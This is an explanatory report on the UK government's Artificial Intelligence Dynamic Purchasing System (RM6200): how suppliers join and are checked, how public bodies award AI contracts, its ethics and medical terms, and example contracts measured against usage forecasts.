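# The UK Government's Artificial Intelligence Dynamic Purchasing System (RM6200)

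## What is the AI DPS, and why was it set up?

The Artificial Intelligence Dynamic Purchasing System (AI DPS), reference RM6200, is an electronic list of approved suppliers from which public bodies in the United Kingdom buy artificial intelligence services. Any supplier that meets the entry conditions can join at any time. A buyer invites the listed suppliers that match its needs to bid, and signs a contract with the winner. Crown Commercial Service (CCS), then the government's central purchasing body, opened the list to buyers in September 2020. Its successor, the Government Commercial Agency (GCA), runs it today.

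CCS was a central purchasing body. It set up agreements that other public bodies could use, so that a school or hospital did not have to start from nothing each time it needed laptops, electricity or software. It was an executive agency of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and a trading fund, which meant it covered its costs from its own income. GCA's *Crown Commercial Service (CCS)* credits it with £4.6 billion of "commercial benefits" in 2024/25, which is the agency's own figure. About £33 billion of public spending passed through CCS agreements in the year to March 2025, according to *'Greater value for the nation'* (2025) on the trade news site IT Channel Oxygen. The whole public sector spends more than £400 billion a year on goods and services, according to Government Commercial Agency (2026).

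On 1 April 2026 CCS merged with several of the Cabinet Office's commercial teams to form GCA, after two internal reviews of how the Cabinet Office and its agencies work. Very little changed for users of the AI DPS. GCA told buyers and suppliers that existing agreements and the contracts under them would stay valid on the same terms. Many RM6200 documents still carry the CCS name.

### Why buyers need a lawful route

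A public body that wants an AI system has to follow procurement rules when choosing a supplier. In 2020 the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 governed most public buying. They required both buyers and suppliers to follow fair, transparent and equitable processes, as CCS reminded bidders in *Dynamic Purchasing System (DPS) Needs*. For larger contracts, that generally meant advertising the work and letting suppliers compete. A "direct award", in which the buyer gives a contract to one supplier without competition, was lawful only in certain circumstances. Buyers could break this rule even when using an existing agreement. Procurement Portal's *Using framework agreements under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015*, a guide from the law firm Mills & Reeve, warns that a body using an agreement it has no right to use may be making an illegal direct award, and that a rival supplier could ask a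 court to declare the contract ineffective.

Public bodies are therefore interested in ready-made "routes to market", the procurement term for lawful ways of reaching suppliers. A council buying a chatbot without one would have to advertise the contract itself and check every bidder's standing before comparing bids. If a central body has already advertised the arrangement and checks suppliers when they join, the council can go more or less directly to the bidding stage. The council must still run its own competition properly, as CCS told authorities using centrally run systems in its guidance *Dynamic Purchasing Systems* (2016).

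The Procurement Act 2023 replaced the 2015 Regulations in February 2025. The older rules still apply to the AI DPS because they cover any system set up under them until it closes, according to the Cabinet Office's *Guidance* (2025) on the changeover.

### How a DPS differs from a framework agreement

CCS mostly offered two kinds of shared agreement, frameworks and dynamic purchasing systems. A framework agreement, the more familiar kind, sets the terms, especially on price, for contracts that buyers will place over a given period. *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015* (2015) cover frameworks in regulation 33 and dynamic purchasing systems in regulation 34, and the two differ considerably in practice.

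| | Framework agreement | Dynamic purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Suppliers chosen at the start; closed to newcomers afterwards | Any supplier that meets the criteria, at any time, with no cap on numbers |
| What a supplier submits to get in | A tender | Evidence that it is suitable, with no tender |
| How a buyer awards a contract | Direct award in some cases, or further competition | Further competition only |
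| How long it lasts | Four years at most, save in exceptional cases | No fixed maximum |

The rule against direct awards follows from how suppliers join the DPS. A supplier on a framework has already tendered, so a buyer can place an order without another competition if the framework sets out all the terms and objective conditions for choosing between suppliers. A supplier on a DPS has shown only that it is fit to do this kind of work, and nobody has yet compared its price or proposal with anyone else's. CCS reasoned in 2016 that value for money can therefore be established only through the tender for each contract, and that equal treatment entitles every supplier in the relevant category to bid. Small contracts are not exempt, and a buyer can deal with a single supplier only if just one has qualified for the category.

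The openness of a DPS comes with lighter checks on suppliers. In a slide deck, *Data Analytics & AI. Enabling Public Sector delivery*, Steve Taylor, a head of strategy at CCS, wrote that most frameworks have "rigorous evaluation and ongoing compliance", while DPSs have "basic supplier compliance checks". Buyers can therefore infer less about a supplier from its place on the AI DPS than from a place on a typical framework, and they have to do more of the assessment themselves when they run a tender.

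AI is not an obvious fit for a DPS. Regulation 34 allows a DPS for "commonly used purchases" that are generally available on the market. The Regulations do not define the phrase, but in 2016 CCS took it to mean largely off-the-shelf needs that a buyer can specify closely in advance. It warned that one-off, heavily bespoke or highly complex requirements were unlikely to suit. Four years later, CCS described AI as "an emerging market" in the notice that launched the AI DPS. It also offered buyers bespoke specifications, and contracts of up to four years to allow for "large and complex projects". A licence for an existing chatbot easily meets the 2016 guidance, but a model that a supplier builds from scratch on one department's records looks much more like the purchases CCS had warned about.

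None of this makes the AI DPS unlawful, since the 2016 document is only guidance. There was also a decent argument for using a DPS. In a young market, a four-year framework would have shut out every firm that started up after the first few months, whereas CCS had noted in the same guidance that start-ups would not be "frozen out" of a DPS. The launch notice on the government's Contracts Finder site gives the aim as "a simple route" to AI services with a wide range of competition (Crown Commercial Service, 2020). CCS seems to have cared more about letting new suppliers join than about how standard the product was.

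### Who may buy

Eligible buyers include ministerial departments and their agencies, the NHS, police forces, fire and ambulance services, schools and universities, and councils down to parish level. Housing associations, hospices, national parks, public pension funds and central banks are also eligible. So are charities, which is less usual for what people tend to call government procurement. CCS restricted use to bodies that existed on 3 August 2020, the date it submitted the formal notice. Each buyer signs and manages its own contracts, while CCS, and now GCA, manages only the overall agreement.

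### The gap CCS said it was filling

The fullest account of why CCS set the system up is its *Buyer Needs*, part of the pack that it issued to bidders in 2020. There CCS stated that it had no commercial agreement "associated directly with the provision of Artificial Intelligence". Public bodies could get some AI through four other agreements, and CCS gave the limit of each in a phrase:

- **Automation Marketplace** was a DPS for robotic process automation, which is software that carries out routine clerical steps such as copying data between systems.
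- **Digital Outcomes and Specialists** covered the development of applications, but only where all the intellectual property passed to the buyer.
- **G-Cloud** covered cloud-hosted, commercial off-the-shelf applications and nothing else.
- **SPARK**, also a DPS, covered AI services that delivered "radical and disruptive innovation".

Under CCS's limits, a purchase could fall between them. Suppose a hospital trust wants an established product that reads scans, wants the supplier to adapt it, and wants to run it on the trust's own servers. The product is not cloud-hosted, which rules out G-Cloud. The supplier will want to keep the rights to its model, which rules out Digital Outcomes and Specialists. Reading scans is not clerical automation, and a product that other hospitals already use is not radical. Intellectual property probably mattered most in practice, because an AI supplier's main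 asset is often a model that it adapts for one customer after another. GCA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the current page for buyers, still lists intellectual property terms written for the AI market among the benefits of the AI DPS.

Still, public bodies could already buy some AI through existing agreements, even if those agreements did not suit it well. *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), which the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence published that June with help from CCS, recommended G-Cloud, Digital Outcomes and Specialists and SPARK as "useful starting points" for buying AI, and did not mention the limits that CCS would soon list. CCS's table does not show how much AI public bodies were already buying through the four agreements, or how many purchases had failed for lack of a route. Mark Say (2020) reported in *CCS plans AI procurement framework*, on the news site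 UKAuthority, that other agreements, notably the Automation Marketplace, already contained elements of the new one, but that this was the first to aim at a wide range of AI.

The older routes remained available after the AI DPS launched. Taylor's slides, which date from some years after the launch, still list G-Cloud, the Automation Marketplace and SPARK alongside the AI DPS, and mark a "clear overlap" between the analytics services on the Automation Marketplace and those on the AI DPS. A buyer who had found four partial routes confusing in 2020 now had another to consider, although its name at least showed that it covered AI.

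### The policy behind it

CCS also presented the system as part of government AI policy. *Buyer Needs* refers to the AI Sector Deal, a set of measures and targets meant to put the UK at the forefront of AI, which CCS dates to May 2019. It also cites the June 2018 Data Ethics Framework, a set of principles for using data in the public sector, and tells public bodies to use the June 2020 *Guidelines* for contracts they award through the AI DPS.

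The *Guidelines*, which supply much of the reasoning for the system, start from the premise that buyers may struggle to find the best route to market for a new technology, reach innovative suppliers, or write suitable contract terms. They also treat public spending as a way to encourage AI development in the UK. The *Guidelines* are dated 8 June, almost two months before CCS submitted the formal notice, yet they already describe its AI DPS as the first example of a specialist AI route, so CCS's plans were evidently well advanced by then. So from the beginning, the system was meant to help public bodies save time and raise productivity, and to give AI firms, including small ones, an easier way into a large market.

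### What counts as AI

CCS took its definition of AI from existing government guidance. The glossary in *Buyer Needs* defines AI as the use of digital technology to create systems that can perform "tasks commonly thought to require intelligence". It adds that AI generally involves machines using statistics to find patterns in large amounts of data, and describes AI as the ability to perform repetitive tasks with data without constant human guidance.

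This is broad, and in one respect broader than its source. The *Guidelines* combine the last two ideas in one sentence, which says that machines find patterns in data and then use them to do repetitive tasks. CCS split that sentence into two bullet points, so repetitive data work without much supervision now reads as a sign of AI, whether or not the software has learned anything. Much ordinary automation would meet that description. The *Guidelines* also say they are mostly about machine learning, meaning systems that improve at a task through experience, and CCS's glossary has no such emphasis.

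Suppliers can offer scripted chatbots, data analytics services, tools that help officials make decisions, or software that analyses medical scans. They don't have to sell an AI system, because one of the categories, "AI Discovery", covers advice for organisations that are new to AI and want to know what it could do for them. Suppliers select their categories when they join, and buyers later use these categories as filters.

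The advantage of such a loose definition is that it can cover later technology. A narrow one written in 2020 might have excluded the general-purpose language models that came into wide use a few years later, and would have needed rewriting. CCS's wording already covers them, and GCA's current page lists the same product types that CCS chose at the start. The drawback is that a contract awarded through the AI DPS might pay for a diagnostic system, a dashboard or a consultant's report, so the system's total spending is only a rough measure of how much AI the public sector has adopted.

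### The launch

CCS submitted the contract notice on 3 August 2020, opened the system to suppliers on 5 August and planned to open it to buyers on 3 September. The time between the notice and the planned opening to buyers was about as short as the law allowed, since regulation 34 gives suppliers at least 30 days from the date the notice is sent to ask to join. CCS's notice *Extension of existing Dynamic Purchasing System for Artificial Intelligence DPS* (2025) confirms 3 September 2020 as the start date.

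CCS initially planned to run the system for 18 months, with the option of two one-year extensions, but it is now due to run until February 2029. CCS expected contracts worth £25 million in the first year and £50 million in each of the next three, if the system ran that long. These estimates total £175 million, compared with the £200 million given in the contract notice. CCS did not guarantee suppliers a minimum amount of work.

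The CCS entry on the government's supplier registration site gives a different start date, 3 August 2022, exactly two years after the notice, without explanation. The system must have begun earlier, because in April 2022 CCS published a notice, *Artificial Intelligence Dynamic Purchasing System* (2022), extending it beyond its first 18 months.

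## How do suppliers join, how do buyers award contracts, and what is checked?

A supplier joins the AI DPS by completing two online questionnaires and accepting a standard contract. The supplier does not have to quote a price or demonstrate any software. Crown Commercial Service explains the procedure in *DPS Needs*, its instructions to applicants, which it revised in 2023.

### Joining the list

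Suppliers first register on the government's Supplier Registration Service. Registration is free, according to *Dynamic Purchasing System*, Crown Commercial Service's entry page for applicants. Suppliers need a DUNS number, an identifier that the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet gives to businesses. Companies can also apply as a group under a lead member, but every member must pass the financial check.

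The supplier then completes two questionnaires. The Selection Questionnaire is a standard form about the company, covering matters such as insurance and past misconduct. In the DPS Questionnaire, which is specific to the AI DPS, the supplier ticks the services it can provide. Once the supplier moves on to the DPS Questionnaire, it cannot change its answers to the Selection Questionnaire. It can change its list of services even after joining, but that sends the application back for assessment.

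CCS, and now GCA, then checks the answers and may ask for more information. If there is a problem, the agency and the supplier have up to 15 working days to fix it. If they don't, the agency rejects the application "as an interim measure", and the supplier can apply again.

A successful applicant receives the DPS Appointment Form, the contract that admits it to the list. Every supplier accepts the same terms and cannot negotiate them. A company may pay a bid writer to prepare its application, but it must submit the application and sign the form itself. Once it agrees to the terms online, its status changes to "Appointed" and buyers can invite it to bid.

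Crown Commercial Service's *DPS Appointment Form* (2022) lists pricing as "N/A", so suppliers join without agreeing to any maximum price or day rate. Buyers learn what a service will cost only when the bids arrive.

### The pass or fail tests

A supplier has to pass all of the following tests, so far as they apply to it.

| Subject | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|
| Finances | A Dun & Bradstreet score of at least 35, or other acceptable evidence, or a guarantor |
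| Insurance | £5 million employer's liability, £1 million public liability and £1 million professional indemnity |
| Cyber security | Cyber Essentials, the basic level of a government-backed certification scheme |
| Paying subcontractors | At least 95% of supply chain invoices paid within 60 days, or at least 75% with an acceptable plan to improve |
| Policies | A lawful equality and diversity policy, compliance with the government's code of conduct for suppliers, and evidence of compliance with the Modern Slavery Act if it applies |
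| Past conduct | No legal grounds for exclusion, or proof that the company has put matters right |

The financial test is flexible. A start-up with no credit score, for example, can submit a cash flow forecast and a letter from its bank, and CCS then assesses the risk itself. The payment test applies only to suppliers that will use subcontractors. Any such supplier that pays between 75% and 95% of its invoices on time must submit an action plan signed off by a director and publish at least a summary of it.

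CCS admits suppliers mostly on the basis of their own answers. It looks up the credit score itself, but it asks for copies of the insurance and Cyber Essentials certificates only after it has appointed the supplier. It can reject anyone who gives false or misleading information, and it can end the contract of a supplier that fails to keep up its Cyber Essentials certification.

The Selection Questionnaire also has three questions asking for examples of past contracts, but CCS marks all three "not applicable" for the AI DPS. This helps new firms, which may have good products but no public sector customers yet. It also means a company can join without showing that it has ever delivered an AI project.

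### The four filters

The services that suppliers tick fall under four filters, which the Government Commercial Agency still uses.

| Filter | Options |
|---|---|
| Scope of engagement | AI Discovery; Licensing, Customisation and Support; End-to-end Partnerships |
| Type of AI | AI Applications; Data and Analytics; Augmented Decision Making; Medical AI Technology; Virtual Assistants and Chatbots |
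| Medical AI technology | Screening; Diagnosis; Augmented Decision Making; Improving System Efficiency |
| Sector | Blue Light; Central Government; Devolved Administration; Health; Local Government; Not-for-profit |

"Blue light" means the emergency services, and "augmented decision making" means software that helps a person decide. An "end-to-end partnership" combines discovery work with the supply and support of a system. Suppliers see the medical filter only if they have ticked "Medical AI Technology" under "type of AI".

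The filters are fairly crude. Schools and universities may use the AI DPS, but the sector filter has no option for education. Buyers cannot filter by accuracy, model type or explainability. CCS tells suppliers to tick only what they can deliver, but it does not ask for past contracts, so it has little evidence to check their selections against.

### How a buyer awards a contract

A buyer registers on the same site as the suppliers. The Government Commercial Agency encourages buyers to talk to the market before they use the filters, which is sensible, because the choice of filters decides who can bid. The buyer then does the following:

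1. It ticks the filters that describe its requirement. The system produces a list of suppliers that match every one of them.
2. It saves the list and exports it as a spreadsheet with contact details.
3. It invites every supplier on the list to bid against a detailed specification and evaluation criteria, using its own tendering software or GCA's, which is free.
4. It allows at least ten days for bids.
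5. It evaluates the bids and awards the contract.

The list is valid for two working days after it is created, because new suppliers may join at any time. A buyer that misses this window has to run the search again. GCA warns that leaving out eligible suppliers could breach procurement regulations, so a buyer should not cut a long list down to the names it recognises. A buyer can lawfully shorten the list with extra filters only if the requirement calls for them.

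The buyer writes the specification and chooses the evaluation criteria, so much depends on how well it understands what it is buying. It can score quality, price and "cultural fit", which includes social value (wider benefits such as local training or jobs).

A contract can last up to 48 months, including any extension, and Crown Commercial Service limits the extension to 24 months. A two-year contract can therefore run for up to four years, and a one-year contract for up to three. Contracts may outlast the AI DPS, so one signed just before the system closes in February 2029 could continue into early 2033.

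### A worked example

This example is invented. A district council wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about bins, parking and council tax. It expects to pay £300,000, excluding VAT, over three years. The council already knows what it wants, so it does not need discovery work, and it ticks:

- **Scope of engagement:** Licensing, Customisation and Support
- **Type of AI:** Virtual Assistants and Chatbots
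- **Medical AI technology:** nothing
- **Sector:** Local Government

The council exports its list on Monday 11 January 2027 and sends the invitations that day. If the ten days are calendar days and the day of sending does not count, the earliest deadline for bids is Thursday 21 January. The council can start evaluating on Friday 22 January. GCA's buying steps include no minimum evaluation period, so in theory the council could choose a winner that day, eleven days after exporting the list.

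Few councils would meet that timetable, and few should try. It leaves out the weeks spent writing a specification, talking to suppliers and getting spending approval. Ten days is also short for a supplier to price the work and give serious answers about its data and testing.

The winning supplier owes GCA a management levy of 1% of the charges it invoices, excluding VAT. On £300,000 that is £3,000, or £1,000 a year if the supplier invoices £100,000 a year. The council does not pay the levy directly, though suppliers presumably allow for it in their prices. The council could later extend the contract by up to a year, and the supplier would owe 1% of the charges for that period too.

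### The ethics terms

The procedure described so far could apply to almost any service. The AI-specific terms are mostly about ethics, and they came out of criticism of an older CCS system. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, published *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* on 10 February 2020, six months before the launch.

The Committee on Standards in Public Life criticised the Digital Marketplace, CCS's online catalogue of technology services. It found that a company had only to fill in a "tick-box questionnaire" to advertise there, and that the questionnaire did not cover managing ethical standards. Officials and suppliers also told the Committee that tenders and contracts for AI did not usually cover ethics. Buyers often considered it midway through development, if at all.

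The Committee knew that CCS was preparing a specialist AI agreement. In its sixth recommendation, it said CCS should include "practical tools" in the agreement to help public bodies find AI products and services that met their ethical requirements. It suggested classifying products in the marketplace by features such as explainability, meaning how far people can understand why a system produced a given result. It also pointed to Canada's register of responsible AI companies. In its fifth recommendation, the Committee called on government to write ethical standards explicitly into tenders and contracts.

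Crown Commercial Service (CCS) responded to the Committee's report with two documents. One is the *Data Ethics Letter of Understanding* (2020), which cites the report as its basis and is for suppliers to sign. Its example requirements say that a supplier should be able to explain its system's outputs to non-experts, identify the limits of its data, describe how it reduces bias, and state how much human decision-making remains at critical points. Buyers may also ask for evidence that the supplier followed the government's Data Ethics Framework.

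The binding part of the letter is narrower. The supplier acknowledges that, if a buyer says its procurement has an "ethical dimension", the supplier will bid only if it is willing to deliver that dimension as well as the technical work. CCS put the same rule in the AI DPS specification. If the council in the example never mentions ethics in its tender, its chatbot supplier must still obey data protection and equality law, but the promise in the letter does not apply.

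The other document, Crown Commercial Service's *Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers*, is a template with questions that a buyer "could" add to an invitation to tender. The more searching ones cover the data used to train the system, how the supplier tests for bias, whether it would allow an independent audit, and how it will stop the service drifting from its intended purpose. A buyer can also use the template to request case studies of earlier uses, "if applicable", and so get the evidence of experience that CCS does not require at entry.

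The template is the kind of practical tool the Committee wanted, and a buyer who used all of it would learn a lot about a product. Its weakness is that it is optional. The Committee had just reported that buyers tended to leave ethics out of their tenders, yet CCS wrote a rule that applies only when a tender includes ethics. The four filters also don't cover explainability, although the Committee had suggested it.

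Crown Commercial Service's later *Buyer's Guidance* on AI goes slightly further, advising buyers to apply the template whenever AI is a core or secondary part of a requirement, but it does not make this mandatory. A 2024 policy note gives buyers further questions about how suppliers use AI, but these too are optional and "for information only", according to Procurement Pathway's *PPN 02/24 (PCR 2015)*.

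The template is also out of date. It has no question about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. The government's current *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, suggests that buyers ask how often a system built on a language model hallucinates and under what conditions. The council would benefit from adding that question, since a chatbot that gives a false council tax deadline could cost a resident money.

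### What the government told the Committee

In May 2021, DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy, published the *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report*, which answered the fifth and sixth recommendations together. It presented the AI DPS as part of the answer and stated that setting it up had included "establishing a baseline ethical standard that suppliers must meet" before joining, giving the Data Ethics Framework as an example.

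That is hard to reconcile with the tests in *DPS Needs*. Suppliers must meet general standards of conduct, such as those on modern slavery and equality, but none of the pass or fail tests requires them to show that they follow the Data Ethics Framework, which has no pass mark. DCMS may have had the letter of understanding in mind, but the letter's main commitment depends on what a buyer later puts in a tender, so "baseline" is too strong.

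The Committee followed up on the reply in July 2023, when its chair, Evans (2023), asked the government in *Lord Evans to Minister for AI* what progress it had made on all eight of the report's recommendations, including the two on procurement.

### Medical AI

CCS was much more specific about health. In *Buyer Needs* it named the standards that suppliers of medical AI have to meet where they apply:

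- If the software counts as a medical device, the supplier must register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and obtain a CE mark of the right class.
- If the AI provides a regulated health or care service, it needs registration with the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers in England.
- Suppliers must follow the evidence standards of NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS. These cover clinical safety and economic value.
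- NHS projects must meet two clinical risk standards, DCB0129 for making health IT systems and DCB0160 for deploying and using them, along with ISO 14971 on risk management for medical devices.
- Suppliers must respect patients' right to opt out of some uses of their data. They must apply to the Health Research Authority if they process identifiable data without consent.

These duties are much firmer than the general ethics terms because they apply whether or not a buyer declares an ethical dimension, and several involve a regulator independent of the purchase. A hospital buying software to read scans can ask for a registration number, but a council buying a tool to rank housing applications, which could also do serious harm, has only general standards and whatever requirements it writes into its own tender.

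The difference comes more from the health sector's older rules than from anything CCS invented. The entry check doesn't cover the medical standards. CCS marks the questionnaire's NHS questions "not applicable", as it does the questions on past contracts, so a supplier can tick "Diagnosis" and join before anyone has seen its registration. The hospital still has to check even a product with a CE mark because, by CCS's own definition, a manufacturer that applies the mark declares "on his sole responsibility" that the product meets the legal requirements.

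### Does anyone check the AI?

The entry tests examine the company and not its AI. Cyber Essentials concerns the supplier's own IT security, and a credit score doesn't measure whether a model works. The specification adds duties such as information security, accessibility and staff vetting, but these apply to the delivery of the service and would suit most IT contracts. Taylor, of CCS, called the entry check basic.

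It is less clear that CCS should have tested suppliers' AI when they joined. Some suppliers sell only advice and have no system to test. Others sell several products and update them often, so test results would soon be out of date. Performance also depends on the setting. A chatbot that answers well for one council may do badly with another council's web pages, and nobody knows what a system will be used for until a buyer issues a tender.

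This approach leaves each buyer to investigate the same products for itself, and a parish council or small charity is unlikely to have anyone who can judge a supplier's answer about training data. Buyers may also have more bids to assess, since Taylor expected generative AI to make bids easier to write and so increase the number in each competition. He told buyers that it "remains imperative to assess capability and capacity". CCS could have spared them some of this work by checking suppliers' experience centrally, without testing any software.

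Suppliers must pass the entry tests to join the AI DPS, but this does not ensure that they have expertise in AI, because a company can pass every test without giving any evidence of it. A minister has described the tests more generously. In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office how GCA would identify, accredit and engage suppliers of AI expertise, and the junior minister Chris Ward answered that the AI DPS was the main route. According to Ward (2026), in *Public Sector*, all providers must show that they meet "the required standards and assessment criteria", which ensures that "high-quality expertise" is available.

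## What has been bought through it, and how much is it used?

Public bodies have used the AI DPS to buy advice, research, trials of new services and software that analyses X-rays. They seem to have used it far less than Crown Commercial Service (CCS) expected. By January 2026 Tussell, a company that sells data on UK public contracts, had identified 44 contracts worth £42 million, about a quarter of what CCS forecast for the first four years. The total probably contains some errors, but not enough to account for the difference.

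### Six contracts

A "call-off" is a contract placed under a shared agreement. The six call-offs below are examples whose public paperwork links them to RM6200. They can't show what a typical purchase looks like.

| Buyer | Supplier | Date | Value | Closest filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) | Bayes Impact France | December 2021 | £146,875 | Augmented Decision Making; Central Government |
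| Department for Education | Faculty | September 2023 | £349,699 | AI Discovery; AI Applications; Central Government |
| Department of Health and Social Care | Faculty | March 2024 | £2,034,755 | Medical AI Technology; Improving System Efficiency; Health |
| Crown Prosecution Service | Kainos | August 2024 | About £125,000 | AI Discovery; Central Government; five others |
| DWP | IBM | September 2025 | £9 million, or up to £27 million if extended | End-to-end Partnerships; AI Applications; Central Government |
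| Health Research Authority | Thevisionarys | May 2026 | £95,000 | AI Discovery; Health |

The last column is partly a matter of judgement, because most of the buyers did not publish all the filters they used.

The earliest of the six was a small trial of a job-matching service for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. DWP's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2021), the standard order form for the AI DPS, sets out the terms. Bayes Impact, based in Paris, would run the service for six months for at least 1,250 people, and DWP could send up to 4,000 at no extra cost. If DWP used the whole allowance, the price per person would fall from £117.50 to about £37. In a parallel order, DWP agreed to pay extra for each user above 1,250, so it was apparently trying two suppliers on different terms.

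The Department for Education also bought exploratory research. Its *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2023) sets out a contract to study generative AI in schools and colleges. Faculty, a London AI company, would help to draw up 20 possible uses and test them at hackathons (short, intensive events for trying out software). It would then train a model for tasks that existing tools could not manage. The department asked bidders how they would handle ethics, safeguarding and data protection. It also asked for proof that they had trained generative AI before, which CCS does not ask for when a supplier joins.

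Faculty also won the medical contract. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS AI Deployment Platform* (2024) describes a cloud-based platform on which hospitals could run imaging products from several AI companies. The department planned to install the products in two groups of hospitals, first running them in "shadow mode" (alongside normal work, without affecting it) and then possibly putting them into live use. Faculty expected to subcontract 52% of the work, including the underlying imaging platform.

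The department bought at least one of the products separately through the AI DPS. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHSX* (2024), Lunit, a South Korean company, won a contract worth up to £223,543 for software that reads chest X-rays. Bidding closed on 6 November 2023 and the department awarded the contract on 20 May 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2024). The department took more than six months to choose between four bids, although a buyer can in theory go from a list of suppliers to a winner in eleven days.

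The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, bought three months of AI consultancy from Kainos. The CPS's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) gives £125,000 as the figure for calculating liability, so the actual price may have been different. The form's list of filters includes "Improving System Efficiency", which, under CCS's specification, only suppliers of medical AI see. If the CPS searched with that filter, it may have excluded consultancies that had no reason to offer medical AI.

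The Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) contract with IBM, called Nexus AI, is by far the largest of the six. IBM advises on new AI tools, builds trial versions and maintains the ones that go into use. In its planning notice, *Nexus AI* (2025), DWP told interested companies to register on the AI DPS and check that they had selected the right filters, including "Generative AI", "Machine Learning", "AI Safety" and "Data Ethics in Use of AI". None of these appears in the four published filters, so by 2025 the live system apparently let buyers search more finely than the published list suggests, including by type of model.

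The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees health and care research, bought an AI strategy. BidsFactory's *AI Strategic Framework* (2026), a copy of the official notice, describes the job as "Supplier to Develop AI Strategic Framework for the HRA". Stotles' *AI Strategic Framework*, another copy, also names RM6200 as the route. This is a contract for advice, like the Crown Prosecution Service's, and not a framework agreement in the procurement sense, despite its title. Neither contract necessarily put any AI into use.

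### Being listed and winning work

Tussell's page for the AI DPS showed 422 suppliers in January 2026. In May the permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, its most senior official, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that there were 598. Around 85% of them, or roughly 508 companies, were SMEs, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). Some of the increase may be due to new suppliers joining, and some to Tussell's count being out of date.

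Most of these 422 companies have probably won nothing through the AI DPS. Tussell recorded 44 call-offs, so even if each had gone to a different supplier, only about one in ten suppliers would have won a contract, and Faculty won at least two. Tussell will have missed some call-offs, so the real share could be higher, but it would have to have missed a great many for most suppliers to have won a contract.

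The number of bidders varies by contract. Three suppliers bid for the NHS platform, four for the chest X-ray contract and fifteen for Nexus AI. Other suppliers on the list may not have matched the filters, or may have decided that bidding was not worth the effort. A place on the list is easy to get and does not entitle a supplier to any work.

The SME share also covers all suppliers on the list, whether or not they have won contracts. The award notices for the NHS platform, the chest X-ray software and Nexus AI all record that the winner was not an SME. Three contracts are weak evidence, but most of the spending could go to large companies even though most suppliers on the list are small. A breakdown of spending by supplier size would show whether it does.

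The standard terms of the AI DPS require suppliers to promote it. If an eligible public body approaches a supplier directly for similar services, the supplier must tell that body about the system before taking the order. The buyer can still choose not to use the system, but the supplier must then tell the agency.

### The forecast and the contracts found

In 2020 Crown Commercial Service forecast contracts worth £175 million over four years. The comparison with Tussell's figures works out as follows:

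- **Share of the forecast reached:** £42 million ÷ £175 million = 24%
- **Mean call-off:** £42 million ÷ 44 = about £0.95 million

The comparison makes the AI DPS look more heavily used than it is, because the forecast covered four years and Tussell's figure covers more than five. Tussell's figure is only about a tenth of the £400 million estimate that CCS later published on Find a Tender.

The mean is a poor guide to the usual size of a contract because a few large contracts can raise it a lot. Four of the six examples are worth less than £350,000, and one of the large contracts may not belong in the total.

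In August 2024, before Nexus AI, DWP hired IBM for a set of generative AI projects called Lighthouse. The contract was eventually worth up to £13.5 million. Tussell (2025) lists it as awarded under RM6200, but the original award notice on Contracts Finder (2024) describes it as a call-off from G-Cloud. DWP extended the contract in May 2025, saying it needed time to finish a new competition under RM6200 (Department for Work and Pensions, *Gen AI Lighthouse Projects*, 2025). Tussell appears to have mistaken the next contract's procurement route for this one's.

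The next contract was almost certainly Nexus AI, and Tussell (2025) seems to have made the opposite mistake by recording no agreement for it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) named RM6200 in its planning notice, but its award notice, *Nexus AI* (2025), gives only "Restricted procedure". The version on Contracts Finder (Department for Work and Pensions, 2025) mentions a dynamic purchasing system without naming it. The award notice cites the planning notice by number, so readers can trace the route, but a count based on the award notice alone would miss the contract.

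Tussell's page for the AI DPS does not list the 44 call-offs, so it is impossible to be sure which contracts are in the £42 million. If the total includes Lighthouse and leaves out Nexus AI, the corrections would be these:

| What the total includes | Total | Share of the £175 million forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tussell's figure as published | £42 million | 24% |
| Without Lighthouse | £28.5 million | 16% |
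| Without Lighthouse, with Nexus AI at £9 million | £37.5 million | 21% |
| Without Lighthouse, with Nexus AI at £27 million | £55.5 million | 32% |

Even the highest of these figures is less than a third of the forecast, and it includes two extensions that DWP may never use. For the total to reach £175 million, Tussell would have to have missed well over £100 million of other contracts. This is possible, because some notices record the procurement route badly, but it is unlikely.

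### Where public bodies buy AI instead

*UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026), Tussell's monthly survey of the market, counted 2,224 AI contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and October 2026. Public bodies awarded 554 of them in 2026, more than in any earlier year, so the system's low total does not reflect a lack of interest in AI.

Just over a third of the AI contracts went through frameworks or similar shared agreements, compared with about a quarter across all public buying. Buyers using these routes mostly chose ones other than the AI DPS, which is not among the five largest that Tussell lists by value.

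| Route | Value of AI call-offs, 2018 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Servers, Storage & Solutions National Agreement | £176 million |
| Digital Capability for Health 2 | £160 million |
| G-Cloud 14 | £107 million |
| Big Data & Analytics | £92 million |
| G-Cloud 12 | £79 million |

The £42 million that Tussell had found for the AI DPS by January is about half the fifth-place figure. It equals less than 1% of the value of all the AI contracts in the tracker, and the 44 call-offs equal about 2% of the number of contracts. These shares are rough because the tracker starts before the AI DPS opened and runs nine months past Tussell's January figure. About a fifth of the tracker's total value also comes from a £1 billion supercomputer contract that the Met Office gave to Microsoft in 2021. Leaving that out would raise the AI DPS's share of the value only to about 1%.

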